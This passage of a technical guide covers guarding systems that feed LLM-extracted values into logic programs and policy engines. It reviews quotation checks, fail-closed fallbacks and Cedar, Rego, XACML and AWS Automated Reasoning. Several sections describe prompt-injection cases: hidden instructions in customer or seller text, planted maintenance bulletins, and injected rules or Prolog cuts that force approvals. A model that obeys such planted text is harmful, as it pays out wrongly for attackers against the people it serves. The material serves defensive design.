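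Developers can go beyond matching words by requiring the model to support each value with an exact quotation. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Chinese records of satellite vibration tests, from which two models filled in 76 fields. A program checked that each quotation occurred in the records and agreed with the value's numbers and units, then applied keyword rules to particular fields. Together these checks removed 61 values, 53 of which were correct. Many of those 53 had abbreviated or incomplete quotations.

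Checking only the quotations also missed a plausible error. The model Qwen-plus gave 65 g as the acceleration at which the test should abort, but the records give 65 g as the limit on the satellite's response. The quotation was genuine, so only a keyword rule requiring wording about aborting removed the value.

Checking quotations can't reveal what a model has left out. When Wu and colleagues deleted one of the three test axes from a correct record, every remaining quotation was still accurate. Both a second model's extraction and the measurement files exposed the gap. Their preferred policy required the two models to agree and used the files to settle disagreements. It stopped all 16 errors that they had planted in fields the analysis used and none of 23 correct records. A stricter policy that also required every quotation to pass stopped 4 of the 23. But nobody had written those records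 to deceive a model, and a hidden instruction at the refund desk could mislead both models in the same way.

Approximate matching of quotations would save some of the correct values. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which extracts rules from documents, first looks for an exact match and otherwise accepts a character similarity above 0.85. Adding a negation barely changes such a score. "The teapot was damaged when it arrived" and "The teapot was not damaged when it arrived" score 0.95 when compared directly. Fuzzy matching is safer when it is used to find the passage for a human reader, who will see the "not". *AXE* (2026) uses fuzzy matching and word overlap to link each extracted value to the best-matching part of a web page.

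Code can also look for negation. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a parser that combines a small model with rules and discards negated and conditional claims. The paper notes that these checks establish what a text says, not whether it is true.

How strongly a missing word suggests an error depends on the task. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the values that AI agents pass to software tools. A correct value may not appear in the user's request because it is a default, a reformatted date or an inference. In one benchmark, 77% of the default values were correct, compared with 75% of the values that appeared in the request, so a missing word was no evidence of an error. In a benchmark of financial queries, only 45% of values with no traceable source were correct, compared with 97.5% of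 visible ones. A shop would have to measure this on its own emails before choosing a sensible rule.

A second model can judge support by meaning instead of spelling. *ODKE+* (2025) turns each extracted fact into a sentence, asks a model whether the source supports it and keeps the fact only if the answer is yes. This should handle paraphrase and negation better than word matching. But Ma and colleagues found that model judges also depend heavily on visible words. Their seven judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that were visible. When the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, all four judges in that test tended to score the wrong one higher. The judges recovered when a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and wrote down what the value should be.

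None of these methods protects the desk when the attacker wrote the text. The seller's hidden instruction contains the word "other", and a dishonest customer's email contains "damaged", so a program can find either word and a model can quote it. A model judge is also vulnerable to instructions in the text it reads.

Anchoring helps when the anchor text comes from someone the system serves. If the shopping assistant also read product descriptions, and one contained an instruction to show suits, a check against the user's request would still reject `Suits`. The refund desk has no such request to check against, because the email is the untrusted text.

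### Integrity constraints as validators

The two LLMASP constraints are integrity constraints, rules with no left-hand side that forbid whatever is on the right. The refund desk could use them to reject facts that contradict each other or the courier's records:

```
:- amount(C, A), amount(C, B), A != B.
:- reason(C, late), delivered_on_time(C).
```

The first line forbids two different amounts for one claim, which the desk's approval rule would otherwise allow. The second forbids a lateness complaint about a parcel that arrived on time. These lines work in answer set programming, but Prolog would treat them as directives, so a Prolog desk would have to query for violations instead.

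A violated constraint leaves the program with no answer set, and the surrounding code has to handle that case. Suppose the desk approves a claim if `approve(c17)` is true in every answer set, and a developer writes the test with Python's `all`. That function returns true for an empty list, so the code would approve the claim whenever the facts violate a constraint.

Constraints can also hide bad data when a program has many solutions. Suppose a solver chooses a courier for each return, and a constraint excludes couriers whose weight limit is too low. If the model reads 1,200 grams as 12,000, the solver drops the cheaper couriers and picks an expensive one, and nobody sees an error because the program still has a solution. Alviano and colleagues built VALASP, a validation tool for answer set programs, because of this problem.

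With VALASP, the developer specifies each predicate's argument types, ranges and any further conditions in a configuration file. The tool generates a Python validator and a constraint that calls it on every matching fact while the solver grounds the program. If the fact is valid, the validator returns 1 and the constraint has no effect. If not, the validator raises an exception and the run stops before the search for solutions begins.

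VALASP can also limit how many facts a predicate has and what their values add up to. On a published program for a chess puzzle, the limit on the number of facts exposed a board size that someone had apparently left in after testing. The limit on sums guards against overflow, since common solvers use 32-bit integers. In clingo, two incomes of 1.5 billion add up to −1,294,967,296, which would satisfy any positive spending limit. The checks added little time on four benchmark problems. The largest relative increase in average running time was from 0.06 to 0.18 seconds, and the slowest problem went from 3.23 to 3.45 seconds.

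### Checking that the named object exists

LogicBlox, a commercial Datalog platform, has a similar mechanism called schema constraints. Marczak, Zook and colleagues (2009), in *Declarative Reconfigurable Trust Management*, explain that the platform ends evaluation with an error if any rule derives the special predicate `fail()`. Their example derives it whenever an access permission names someone who is not a registered user. A right arrow gives a shorter notation for such rules. The refund desk could write:

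```
order(C, N) -> claim(C), known_order(N).
```

If claim C names order N, both the claim and the order must exist. The platform treats any order it can't find as nonexistent, so an out-of-date order table would block honest customers with recent orders. The model must not be able to add to this table, because it could then assert `known_order(99)` and make an invented order pass. An existing order may also belong to someone else, so the desk should search for the number only among the customer's own orders.

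Coding agents often refer to files or software packages that don't exist. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) identifies what each proposed action presupposes and checks that it exists before the action runs. On 2,508 expert-labelled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its F1 score of 0.817 implies that it caught about 72% of the faulty actions. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, while the best model judge took 17.7 seconds and had an F1 score of 0.604.

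When StateMirror can't determine whether something exists, it lets the action proceed. That suits a coding agent, which will see an error message and try again. A refund desk usually can't recover a payment as easily, so it should withhold approval if its order database is unavailable.

### Testing whether a value is plausible

A fixed range, such as 0 to 1000 for `amount`, is the same for every claim, whereas a plausibility check uses data about the particular case. For example, a refund shouldn't exceed the price on the order. Wu and colleagues required the satellite's response limit to be between 1 and 20 times the strongest vibration applied, which was 8 g. The resulting range of 8 to 160 g excludes 650 g, where the decimal point has slipped, but not 56 g, which reverses the digits of the correct 65.

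*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies a more precise test to AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. A separate program uses sensor readings to estimate how many cycles of use a machine has left. The agent reads that estimate along with maintenance documents, then requests immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. An attacker can tamper with the sensor readings or put instructions in the documents.

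ConfGuard checks the estimate against the physical fact that a machine's remaining life never increases, and drops by at most one cycle per cycle of use. It takes the last 30 estimates it accepted, adjusts each for the cycles since then, and finds the median. If the new estimate is too far from what this history allows, a human takes over. The researchers set the tolerance using records of machines under normal conditions, so that on average no more than 5% of a machine's genuine readings should go to a human.

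ConfGuard also checks the agent's decision. Suppose the estimated remaining life is 70 cycles, with an error interval from 42.1 to 97.9. A planted service bulletin causes the agent to request immediate maintenance, though it still reports the remaining life truthfully as 70. Checking only the number would let the request through, because 70 is inside the interval. ConfGuard instead derives the decision from the interval by a fixed rule. Immediate maintenance requires the whole interval to be below 25 cycles, and taking no action requires the whole interval to be above 60. This interval meets neither condition and calls for an inspection, so ConfGuard rejects the request.

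The tests used 10,196 windows of sensor readings from 100 simulated jet engines. The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the thresholds and one chance to shift the estimate without raising an alarm. With a fixed physical range check, the attacker could make 52.9% of healthy readings indicate a need for immediate maintenance. With the history check, this fell to 4.6%, and the share of readings from failing engines that the attacker could pass off as healthy fell from 15.1% to zero. The history check sent 2.7% of genuine readings to a human.

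Arunkumar and colleagues then put both checks around an agent running Qwen3-14B. Injected text that tried to change the urgency succeeded 29% of the time against a defensive prompt and never against ConfGuard. They stress that this follows from the design, since ConfGuard rejects any urgency that differs from the one its own rule produces. In effect, the rule decides the urgency and the model only fills in the rest of the work order. The success rate of sensor attacks fell from 54% to 12%, and 8% of genuine decisions went to a human.

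The history check is weaker against an attacker who makes a series of small changes, because each accepted estimate becomes part of the history and can move the reference. Such an attacker could trigger false alarms on 63.8% of healthy readings. Another attack forced 96.1% of decisions onto human staff without trying to evade the check. Injections that changed other fields, such as the part number, still succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 18% without ConfGuard.

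The decision check depends on sensor readings that the documents can't alter. When the researchers removed the history check and attacked the sensors, the decision check enforced decisions based on the false readings, which raised the attack's success rate to 88%.

The refund desk can check `amount` and `late` without relying on the email, because the shop records the price and the courier records the delivery date. Neither records the teapot's condition when the customer opens the box, so an email that falsely reports a broken spout passes every check described here.

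## Fallback values when parsing fails

When `parse_claim` receives a value it can't accept, it raises an error. The calling code can then reject the claim, ask the model again, or drop the bad field and pass the rest to the engine. Whatever the engine receives in place of a valid value is the fallback value, even if it receives nothing. At the refund desk, even dropping a field can lead the engine to approve a claim.

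### How a dropped field can approve a refund

Suppose a developer doesn't want to discard a whole claim because of one bad field, so the code parses each field separately and skips any that fail. For the teapot claim, the model returns a valid reason and amount but returns `"possibly"` for `suspicious`. That isn't a Boolean, so the code adds no `suspicious` fact, `not suspicious(c17)` succeeds, and the shop pays.

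The shop could write the rule so that it needs a positive fact instead:

```
approve(C) :- reason(C, damaged), amount(C, A), 200 >= A, cleared(C).
```

The code adds `cleared(c17)` only if the model returned exactly `false`. With a valid reason and amount, the two rules give these results:

| `suspicious` in the reply | Fact for the original rule | Decision | Fact for the new rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
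| `true` | `suspicious(c17)` | Refuse | None | Refuse |
| `false` | None | Approve | `cleared(c17)` | Approve |
| `"possibly"` | None | Approve | None | Refuse |
| Missing | None | Approve | None | Refuse |

Both rules give the same result when the model's answer is valid, so tests that use only valid answers won't reveal the difference. Under the original rule, the last three rows produce the same program, so the engine can't distinguish a cleared customer from a broken reply. The new rule fails closed, meaning it refuses the sensitive action when a check fails or can't be completed.

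Under the original rule, any reply that fails to parse helps a dishonest customer as much as `false` does, and provoking a refusal may be enough to get one. The new rule prevents this, but it lets the seller block an honest refund with a hidden line that breaks the reply. Failing closed should therefore stop only the automatic payment, and a clerk should read the email before the shop turns the customer down. The new rule also doesn't catch a valid but incorrect `false`.

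### Finding the safe fallback

In a program without negation, removing facts never adds conclusions, because any derivation that works with fewer facts still works when more are added. If the sensitive conclusion is `approve`, leaving out a fact can prevent an approval but can't cause one.

The negation may be outside the rules, though:

```
if not query("blocked(c17)"):
    pay("c17")
```

Here a missing fact can lead to a payment even if the rules for `blocked` contain no negation, because the Python code supplies the negation. Counting can have the same effect. If a rule allows a refund to anyone with fewer than three refunds this year, losing the record of an earlier refund makes the rule easier to satisfy.

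Most programs that use negation keep it stratified, meaning that no predicate depends on its own negation, even indirectly. The engine can then finish working out a predicate before any rule negates it. For a stratified program, a developer can find the safe fallback for each predicate as follows:

1. Choose the sensitive conclusion, such as `approve`.
2. For every rule, draw an arrow from each predicate in the conditions to the predicate on the left. Mark the arrow with a minus sign if the condition is negated.
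3. Follow every path from the predicate in question to the sensitive conclusion, and count the minus signs on each.
4. If every count is even, the predicate supports the conclusion, and the safe fallback is to leave the fact out. If every count is odd, it opposes the conclusion, and the safe fallback is to assert the fact.

Suppose the shop keeps its original approval rule and adds a rule for suspicion:

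```
suspicious(C) :- flagged(C), not regular_customer(C).
```

The path from `flagged` to `approve` has one minus sign, where the approval rule negates `suspicious`, so `flagged` counts against approval. If the code can't parse that field, it should assert `flagged(c17)`. The path from `regular_customer` has two minus signs, so that predicate counts toward approval, and the code should leave it out when parsing fails. If the engine approves the claim with these fallbacks, it would also have approved it with the true values, whatever they were.

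The method covers facts that are either present or absent. A substituted number is different because its effect depends on how the rules compare it. Many programs use 0 when they can't read a number, but at the refund desk 0 satisfies `200 >= A`. Leaving out the `amount` fact is safe because the rule can't succeed without it.

A fallback is safe only for the conclusion the developer traced. Suppose the shop has another rule, `report_fraud(C) :- suspicious(C)`. Asserting `suspicious(c17)` after a failed parse would stop the refund but would also report an honest customer to the fraud team. The shop can avoid this by requiring `cleared` in the approval rule and `suspicious` in the fraud rule. When parsing fails, the code asserts neither, so the shop doesn't pay the refund or report the customer.

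### Trying every possible value

Sometimes one predicate both supports and opposes the same conclusion. Suppose a fourth field records whether the teapot was a gift. For a gift, the shop pays if its records show a gift receipt. Otherwise, it pays if the refund would go back to the card that bought the teapot:

```
pay(C) :- approve(C), gift(C), gift_receipt(C).
pay(C) :- approve(C), not gift(C), same_card(C).
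```

One path from `gift` to `pay` has no minus signs and the other has one, so neither asserting the fact nor leaving it out is safe in general. The code can instead run the query once with `gift(c17)` and once without it, and act only if the results agree. For a claim that has met the other conditions, the outcomes are:

| Shop's records show | Result if a gift | Result if not a gift | Action |
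|---|---|---|---|
| Gift receipt and same card | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Gift receipt only | Pay | Don't pay | Ask a clerk |
| Same card only | Don't pay | Pay | Ask a clerk |
| Neither | Don't pay | Don't pay | Refuse |

In the first and last rows the missing answer makes no difference, so the shop doesn't need it.

With several unreadable fields, the code has to try every combination of their possible values. If all three fields in the original record were unreadable, that would take 8,008 runs, which is still feasible for one short rule. But twenty unreadable Boolean fields would take over a million runs, and a free-text field has too many values to list. In answer set programming, the choice rule `{gift(c17)}.` lets the solver include or omit the fact, then return only the conclusions that hold in every answer set. The code must still check that at least one answer set exists.

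### Unknown symbols, retries and clerks

Rejecting the whole record is the simplest policy and usually the right one for a record with three short fields. With long records it discards too much data, since one unreadable field out of fifty would mean losing 49 good ones.

Some developers keep the record and put an explicit symbol in the gap, such as `reason(c17, unknown)`. This records that parsing failed, which helps a clerk or an auditor. The symbol is safe in a rule that requires `reason(C, damaged)`, because `unknown` doesn't match `damaged`. But `risk(c17, unknown)` satisfies the condition `not risk(C, high)`, just as the capitalised `High` did.

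Using the same fallback value for every parsing failure can create false matches. Suppose a rule compares the address on a courier's label with the address on an invoice, and the model fails to read either. If the code stores `unknown` for both, the engine treats the addresses as equal. Giving each missing value its own symbol, such as `unknown_1`, prevents the false match, but a rule that looks for different addresses will then find a false mismatch.

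A retry helps when the failure has nothing to do with the email, such as a stray token or a lost connection, but it can do harm when the model had good reason not to give a permitted value. For the earlier email that stated no reason, code that retries until a reply parses discards every "I cannot tell" and records `damaged` 60% of the time, just as masking did. With a limit of three independent attempts, it records `damaged` 16% of the time.

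Retries can also erase a warning. If the first reply sets `suspicious` to true but gives a malformed amount, and the second sets `suspicious` to false and gives a valid amount, code that keeps only the last reply will approve the claim. A safer program keeps any fact that counts against approval, whichever attempt produced it.

Anyone who can write an email that never parses can make the desk use all its attempts. If several layers of software retry independently, their attempts multiply. When a network library tries three times, the parsing code five times and the message queue four times, one email that makes the model time out can cause 60 calls. The shop should set one limit on attempts for the whole process, and another for each customer so that customers can't get more attempts by sending more emails.

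The remaining option is to ask a person. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks the actions of AI agents, compares each command, file path and network address in a proposed action with a list of forbidden patterns and a list of permitted ones. It treats anything that matches neither list as ambiguous, along with any command that appears to hide its contents, for example by encoding them. The most restrictive result applies to the whole action, and the user decides the ambiguous cases.

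An attacker can also overwhelm the clerk with unreadable emails. At a minute each, a thousand would take almost 17 hours to review, delaying honest customers. A separate queue for repeat senders limits the delay. The clerk should see the original email and the shop's records, since a summary by the same model could contain the same error or injection.

### Logics with more than two values

A program can give an unreadable field a third truth value, instead of true or false, and reason with that. In the 1970s, the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed four values (true, false, both and neither) for computers that receive incomplete or conflicting information.

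Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, obtain these values by asking a model two separate questions about a statement. One prompt asks whether the model can verify it, and the other whether the model can refute it:

| | Refuted | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified** | Both | True |
| **Cannot verify** | False | Neither |

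A model could neither verify nor refute the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whose discovery counts. If a reply about verification or refutation contains none of the expected phrases, that half of the answer becomes undefined. The program stores each result so that it can't change during a proof. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound and complete with this arrangement, though their theorem doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are true.

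The two-question method was tested on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks. On the harder science questions, the larger models scored a macro F1 (an average over true and false answers) of 0.70, against 0.63 when they had to say true or false. But the higher score covers only the 59% of pairs on which the model gave a definite answer, and those may have been easier. The method also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

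On those questions, the larger models contradicted themselves on 30% of the answers by both verifying and refuting them, and did neither for 11%. Asking only whether an answer can be verified, or only whether it can be refuted, would miss the contradictions. No model gave an undefined reply, so the experiment didn't test what happens after a parsing failure.

The rules for combining undefined values affect how many claims a clerk has to read. Allen and colleagues use weak Kleene logic, in which "A and B" is undefined whenever either part is. If the teapot costs 450 and `suspicious` is undefined, the whole condition is undefined, even though the claim would be refused whatever the value of `suspicious`. Strong Kleene logic makes "false and undefined" false, so the desk could refuse the claim at once. But strong Kleene logic still gives an undefined result in the gift example. With both a gift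 receipt and the same card, each `pay` rule is undefined, and so is their combination, although trying both true and false for the undefined value shows that the shop should pay in either case.

The refund desk can use the four values without adopting a new logic. The code can store the result as an ordinary fact, such as `suspicion(c17, both)`, and the approval rule can require `suspicion(C, false)`. Every other value, including an undefined one, then leads to a refusal.

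### Probabilities instead of facts

Another way to represent doubt is to attach a probability to each fact. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, do this in a filter for chatbot answers, using ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities. It works in four steps:

1. A chatbot drafts an answer to the user's request.
2. For each predicate in the policy, such as "the request is harmful", a model has to continue a prompt with `True` or `False`. The program divides the probability of `True` by the sum of the two probabilities.
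3. ProbLog combines the results according to the policy's rules.
4. If any rule for unsafe answers exceeds 0.5, the chatbot refuses or rewrites. Otherwise, if a rule for needless refusals exceeds 0.5, it answers helpfully. If no rule does, it keeps to its original course.

In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the chatbot drafted a refusal. PL-Guard gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. The product is about 0.54, just above the threshold, so the chatbot answered the question.

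Chatterji and colleagues tested the system with Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests. A different model graded the answers:

| Method | Unsafe requests answered | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard answered 1 unsafe request and refused 36 safe ones, while the judge answered 12 unsafe requests and refused 13 safe ones. Both took about half a minute per request. A policy with 16 predicates did better than one with 4, which answered 2.0% of the unsafe requests. Expanding the policy to 24 predicates brought no further gain.

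The one unsafe answer concerned a request for another person's official record. The model assigned a probability of only 0.060 that the request was harmful, and ProbLog's inference from that number was correct. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates for third-party records and authorisation, though they think the answer was arguably safe because it referred the user to the proper government office.

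They acknowledge that the probabilities aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the statement is true nine times in ten. Dividing by the combined probability of the two permitted answers also hides any probability the model gave to a third, as masking does.

Multiplying the probabilities creates another problem because it treats the facts as independent. Suppose a rule blocks an answer if the request is harmful and the answer contains harmful detail, and the model assigns each condition a probability of 0.7. The product is 0.49, which is below the threshold, so PL-Guard keeps the draft. If the two facts always occur together, the correct probability is 0.7. Adding conditions to a prohibition can therefore let more answers through, even when each condition is probably true.

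A refund desk would also need a different threshold. If a wrong payment costs 120 and a clerk's check costs 4, paying automatically is cheaper only when the probability of a bad claim is below 4/120, or about 3%. If the model returns nothing readable, there is no probability to compare with that threshold, and an assumed 0.5 would itself be a fallback value.

### What policy engines do with missing data

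Policy engines have their own rules for missing values, and a developer who doesn't know them can write a policy that fails open. In Cedar, the shop might permit refunds for damage up to 200 and add this prohibition:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.suspicious == true };
```

According to Cedar's documentation, each policy evaluates to true, false or an error, and the engine skips any policy that produces an error. If the `reason` field is missing, the engine skips the permission and denies the refund. A prohibition normally overrides every permission, but if `suspicious` is missing, the engine skips the prohibition, applies the permission and allows the refund.

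Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any policy has an error. They rejected the idea because one faulty policy added to a hundred working ones could suddenly shut down an application. The engine reports errors alongside its decision, so an application can choose to refuse a request if any occur.

*Cedar*, a July 2023 post on the blog One Cloud Please, describes a realistic policy that lets users connect to any server but forbids connections to the administration server unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application leaves that field out for outside connections instead of setting it to false. The prohibition then raises an error, and Cedar lets outsiders in. Testing `context has viaAdminNetwork` before reading the field fixes the policy. Cedar's validator can also find the mistake in advance if the developer supplies a schema that marks the field as optional.

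Checking for errors won't catch a value of the wrong type. Cedar treats the string `"possibly"` as unequal to `true`, so the refund prohibition doesn't apply and the engine reports no error. Requiring `context.suspicious == false` in the permission handles both errors and values of the wrong type.

Rego doesn't raise an error for a missing field. Open Policy Agent explains that a reference to it is undefined, and so is any comparison that uses it, even `!=`. But `not` turns an undefined expression into true. Three conditions that look equivalent therefore behave differently in a rule that approves refunds:

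| `suspicious` in the input | `not input.suspicious` | `input.suspicious != true` | `input.suspicious == false` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `false` | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Missing | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| `"possibly"` | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

Only the last condition is safe in every row. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* introduces `not` with a rule that allows a request if `input.user.external` doesn't hold, and a request with no `external` field would satisfy that rule. The page also shows the safer use of `not`, denying a request when a required field is missing.

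The line `default allow := false` makes `allow` false instead of undefined when no rule succeeds, according to the documentation from Styra, the company that created Open Policy Agent. It doesn't help when a parsing failure leaves `input.suspicious` undefined, because a rule that allows requests based on `not input.suspicious` then succeeds.

A rule can fail to deny a request because its error message can't be built. In an example from Open Policy Agent's documentation, a rule denies users from unapproved locations and uses `sprintf` to put the username in the message. If the username is missing, `sprintf` fails and the rule produces no denial, even though the decision doesn't depend on the username. An application that accepts any request that isn't denied would then let the user in. Open Policy Agent recommends a newer way of building strings that inserts `<undefined>` where a value is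 missing.

Engines for the same language may also handle undefined values differently. One test for Microsoft's Rego interpreter negates a list with an undefined member and is labeled incompatible with Open Policy Agent.

XACML, an older policy language, has a separate result for errors. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. A rule is Indeterminate if the engine can't evaluate its condition, for example because a required value is missing. A combining algorithm then merges the results of several rules.

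The choice of algorithm determines whether an error fails open. Suppose one rule permits the refund and a prohibition is Indeterminate. Under "permit-unless-deny", the result is Permit, because no rule returned Deny. Under "deny-overrides", the result is Indeterminate, and the application has to decide. XACML lets the application either refuse everything except a Permit or allow everything except a Deny, and the second option would pay the refund.

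The committee that maintains XACML discussed whether an error that might hide a denial should count as a denial. A contributor to the OASIS mailing list objected that nobody could then tell a real denial from a potential one, and proposed recording which decision the failed rule might have produced. Version 3.0 does this with extended Indeterminate values, which let an application identify errors that could have changed the outcome and ignore the rest.

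Some products now offer stricter behaviour. Cerbos, another policy engine, added a mode that treats errors in conditions as denials instead of silently skipping them. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, an add-on that uses Cedar to control AI agents, denies every action if it can't identify the user.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), returns a separate verdict for each way that translation can fail. It tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy, such as an airline's refund terms. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

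1. Before the service goes into use, a model turns the policy into logical rules and a list of typed variables. Experts can correct the result.
2. For each question and answer, three models independently translate the text into premises and a conclusion. "I'm full-time and have been here 18 months" might become `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, with the conclusion that the employee is eligible for leave.
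3. A solver checks which translations agree in meaning, even if they differ in wording. The confidence score is the share of translations that support the same link from premises to conclusion. A translation that contradicts the premises doesn't count, because a contradiction would imply anything.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, by default all three, the solver checks the conclusion against the policy.

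The possible verdicts, with the responses suggested in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, are:

| Verdict | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or translation is too long or complicated | Shorten the text or simplify the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Compare the readings or ask the user |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for some or all of the text | Add variables or filter out irrelevant text |
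| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy or each other | Check both for mistakes |
| Invalid | The policy implies that the conclusion is false | Block or rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | Supply the missing conditions, ask the user or add a caveat |
| Valid | The conclusion follows | Send the answer |

When a text yields several findings, the overall result is the worst of them. But AWS's ranking doesn't include "no translations", and a valid verdict covers only the parts the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims a right to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for a fake note, the service may find the claim valid and list the fake note among the untranslated premises. As in the original refund desk problem, the discarded information should have blocked the conclusion.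 An application therefore has to check the untranslated parts before it acts.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers about policy documents, running each three times for a total of 1,689 decisions. They made the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition. Soundness here is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, and recall is the share of valid answers that the system approved:

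| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| All three agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 6.6% |

The soundness figure can be misleading because a system that never approved anything would score 100%, so An and colleagues also report recall. Much of LINC's soundness score came from not approving answers, since it failed to produce a usable translation for 696 of the decisions. Of the 179 answers that Amazon's service approved with all three translations in agreement, ten were wrong, or about one in 18.

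Compared with using a single translation, requiring all three to agree prevented 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 correct ones. A clerk therefore has to review about nine more cases for each error avoided, which is worthwhile for a shop that would otherwise lose the price of a teapot. Requiring agreement doesn't catch errors that all the models share. The repeated translations also cost more, and each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

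The models wrote the rules in this test without human corrections. In a smaller test on the airline Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of expert review raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. This smaller test covered only 62 decisions, and the reviewers had used some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

The service can also send its findings back to a chatbot, which revises the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Revision worked for 83% of answers that began as invalid but only 25% of those with an ambiguous translation. Correcting the policy's variables worked better for the ambiguous ones.

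Each retry gives a checker another chance to approve an unsupported answer. For 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents, An and colleagues let a model revise its answer up to ten times, using feedback from each of five checkers. Three of the checkers eventually approved an answer to all 14 questions. The panel of three model judges approved answers to nine, and Amazon's service approved an answer to one.

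## When the model writes rules or queries

Some developers want a model to write more than values. Suppose the shop also sells goods for outside sellers, who pay for their own refunds and publish their terms in prose. The shop adds the condition `seller_allows(C)` to its approval rule and has a model translate each seller's terms into rules for that predicate. From Acme's sentence "We refund damaged items if you tell us within 14 days", the model might write:

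```
seller_allows(C) :- sold_by(C, acme), reason(C, damaged), days(C, D), D < 15.
```

A list of permitted values can't protect this step. A rule can have any number of conditions, so nobody can list the possible rules in advance, and a harmful rule can consist entirely of permitted symbols. If Acme hides an instruction in its terms, the model could write `approve(C) :- sold_by(C, rival)`, which uses only names already in the shop's program but approves every refund that a competitor would have to pay.

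The shop therefore has to restrict the language of the program, which predicates it may define and which it may call, and how much time and memory it may use. A program that meets these restrictions can still misstate Acme's terms.

### Restricting the language

Euclid-MCP, which Bogliolo described in July 2026, doesn't accept Prolog from the model. The model writes in a smaller language called Euclid-IR, where Acme's rule looks like this:

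```
seller_allows($c) IF sold_by($c, acme) AND reason($c, damaged) AND
    days($c, $d) AND $d < 15
```

The server translates this into Prolog by fixed rules. `IF` becomes `:-`, `AND` becomes a comma, `NOT` becomes negation as failure, and `$d` becomes `D`. Comparisons stay as they are.

Euclid-IR has no "or", no lists, no modules and no commands that add or remove facts during a query. It also lacks Prolog's cut, written `!`, which tells the engine to stop looking for alternatives. Bogliolo left these features out to keep the language small and easy to translate for other engines, but their absence also prevents some attacks.

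For example, the shop's code could write `seller_allows(C) :- sold_by(C, acme),` itself and paste in only the remaining conditions, so that Acme's rule applies only to Acme's goods. In Prolog, the text `reason(C, damaged) ; true` would defeat this. The comma ("and") binds more tightly than the semicolon ("or"), so `true` becomes an alternative to all the earlier conditions and the rule always holds. Acme could also use a cut to disable other sellers' rules. When Prolog reaches the clause `seller_allows(C) :- !, fail.`, the call fails without trying any later `seller_allows` rules.

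Euclid-MCP also checks that the program uses only permitted constructs, though the paper doesn't list them, and it keeps built-in predicates for files and networks out of the generated code. The server rejects input over 500 KB and stops after 30 seconds by default. It also limits proofs to 30 levels unless the caller changes the setting. A depth limit can cause wrong answers if an engine treats an abandoned proof as a failed one, because `NOT` then succeeds on a statement that is true but takes 31 levels to prove.

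The small language doesn't protect the decision itself, since `approve($c) IF sold_by($c, rival)` is valid Euclid-IR. In Euclid-MCP 0.4.6, an operator can load a policy when the server starts or register it under a name, so the model only has to send facts for the current session. But the server appends the model's text to a registered policy. In the documentation's example, this text gives Alice a role, and the query then checks who may deploy software. A call that includes its own complete set of rules overrides the preloaded policy, and the server's registration tool can replace a registered policy. A shop that used Euclid-MCP for refunds should set the arguments that select or supply a policy in its own code and withhold the registration tool from the model. Each result includes a hash of the exact text the engine used, which the shop can compare with the hash it expects.

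Neither test in Bogliolo's evaluation included an attack. In the test on 1,053 facts, the model only had to write a query, and its replies averaged 12 tokens. When asked how many users could delete a repository, both models answered 1 without an engine, but the correct answer was 31. In the other test, on five smaller problems with 5 to 15 facts each, the models answered everything correctly with or without the engine.

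### Isolating the process

PrologMCP, published in June 2026, accepts ordinary Prolog source. It starts a separate SWI-Prolog process for each session, so one session can't change another's facts. By default, a query can return up to ten answers, go a million levels deep and run for 30 seconds. The server reports failures, timeouts and exceeded depth limits separately, so an application can tell a timeout from a "no".

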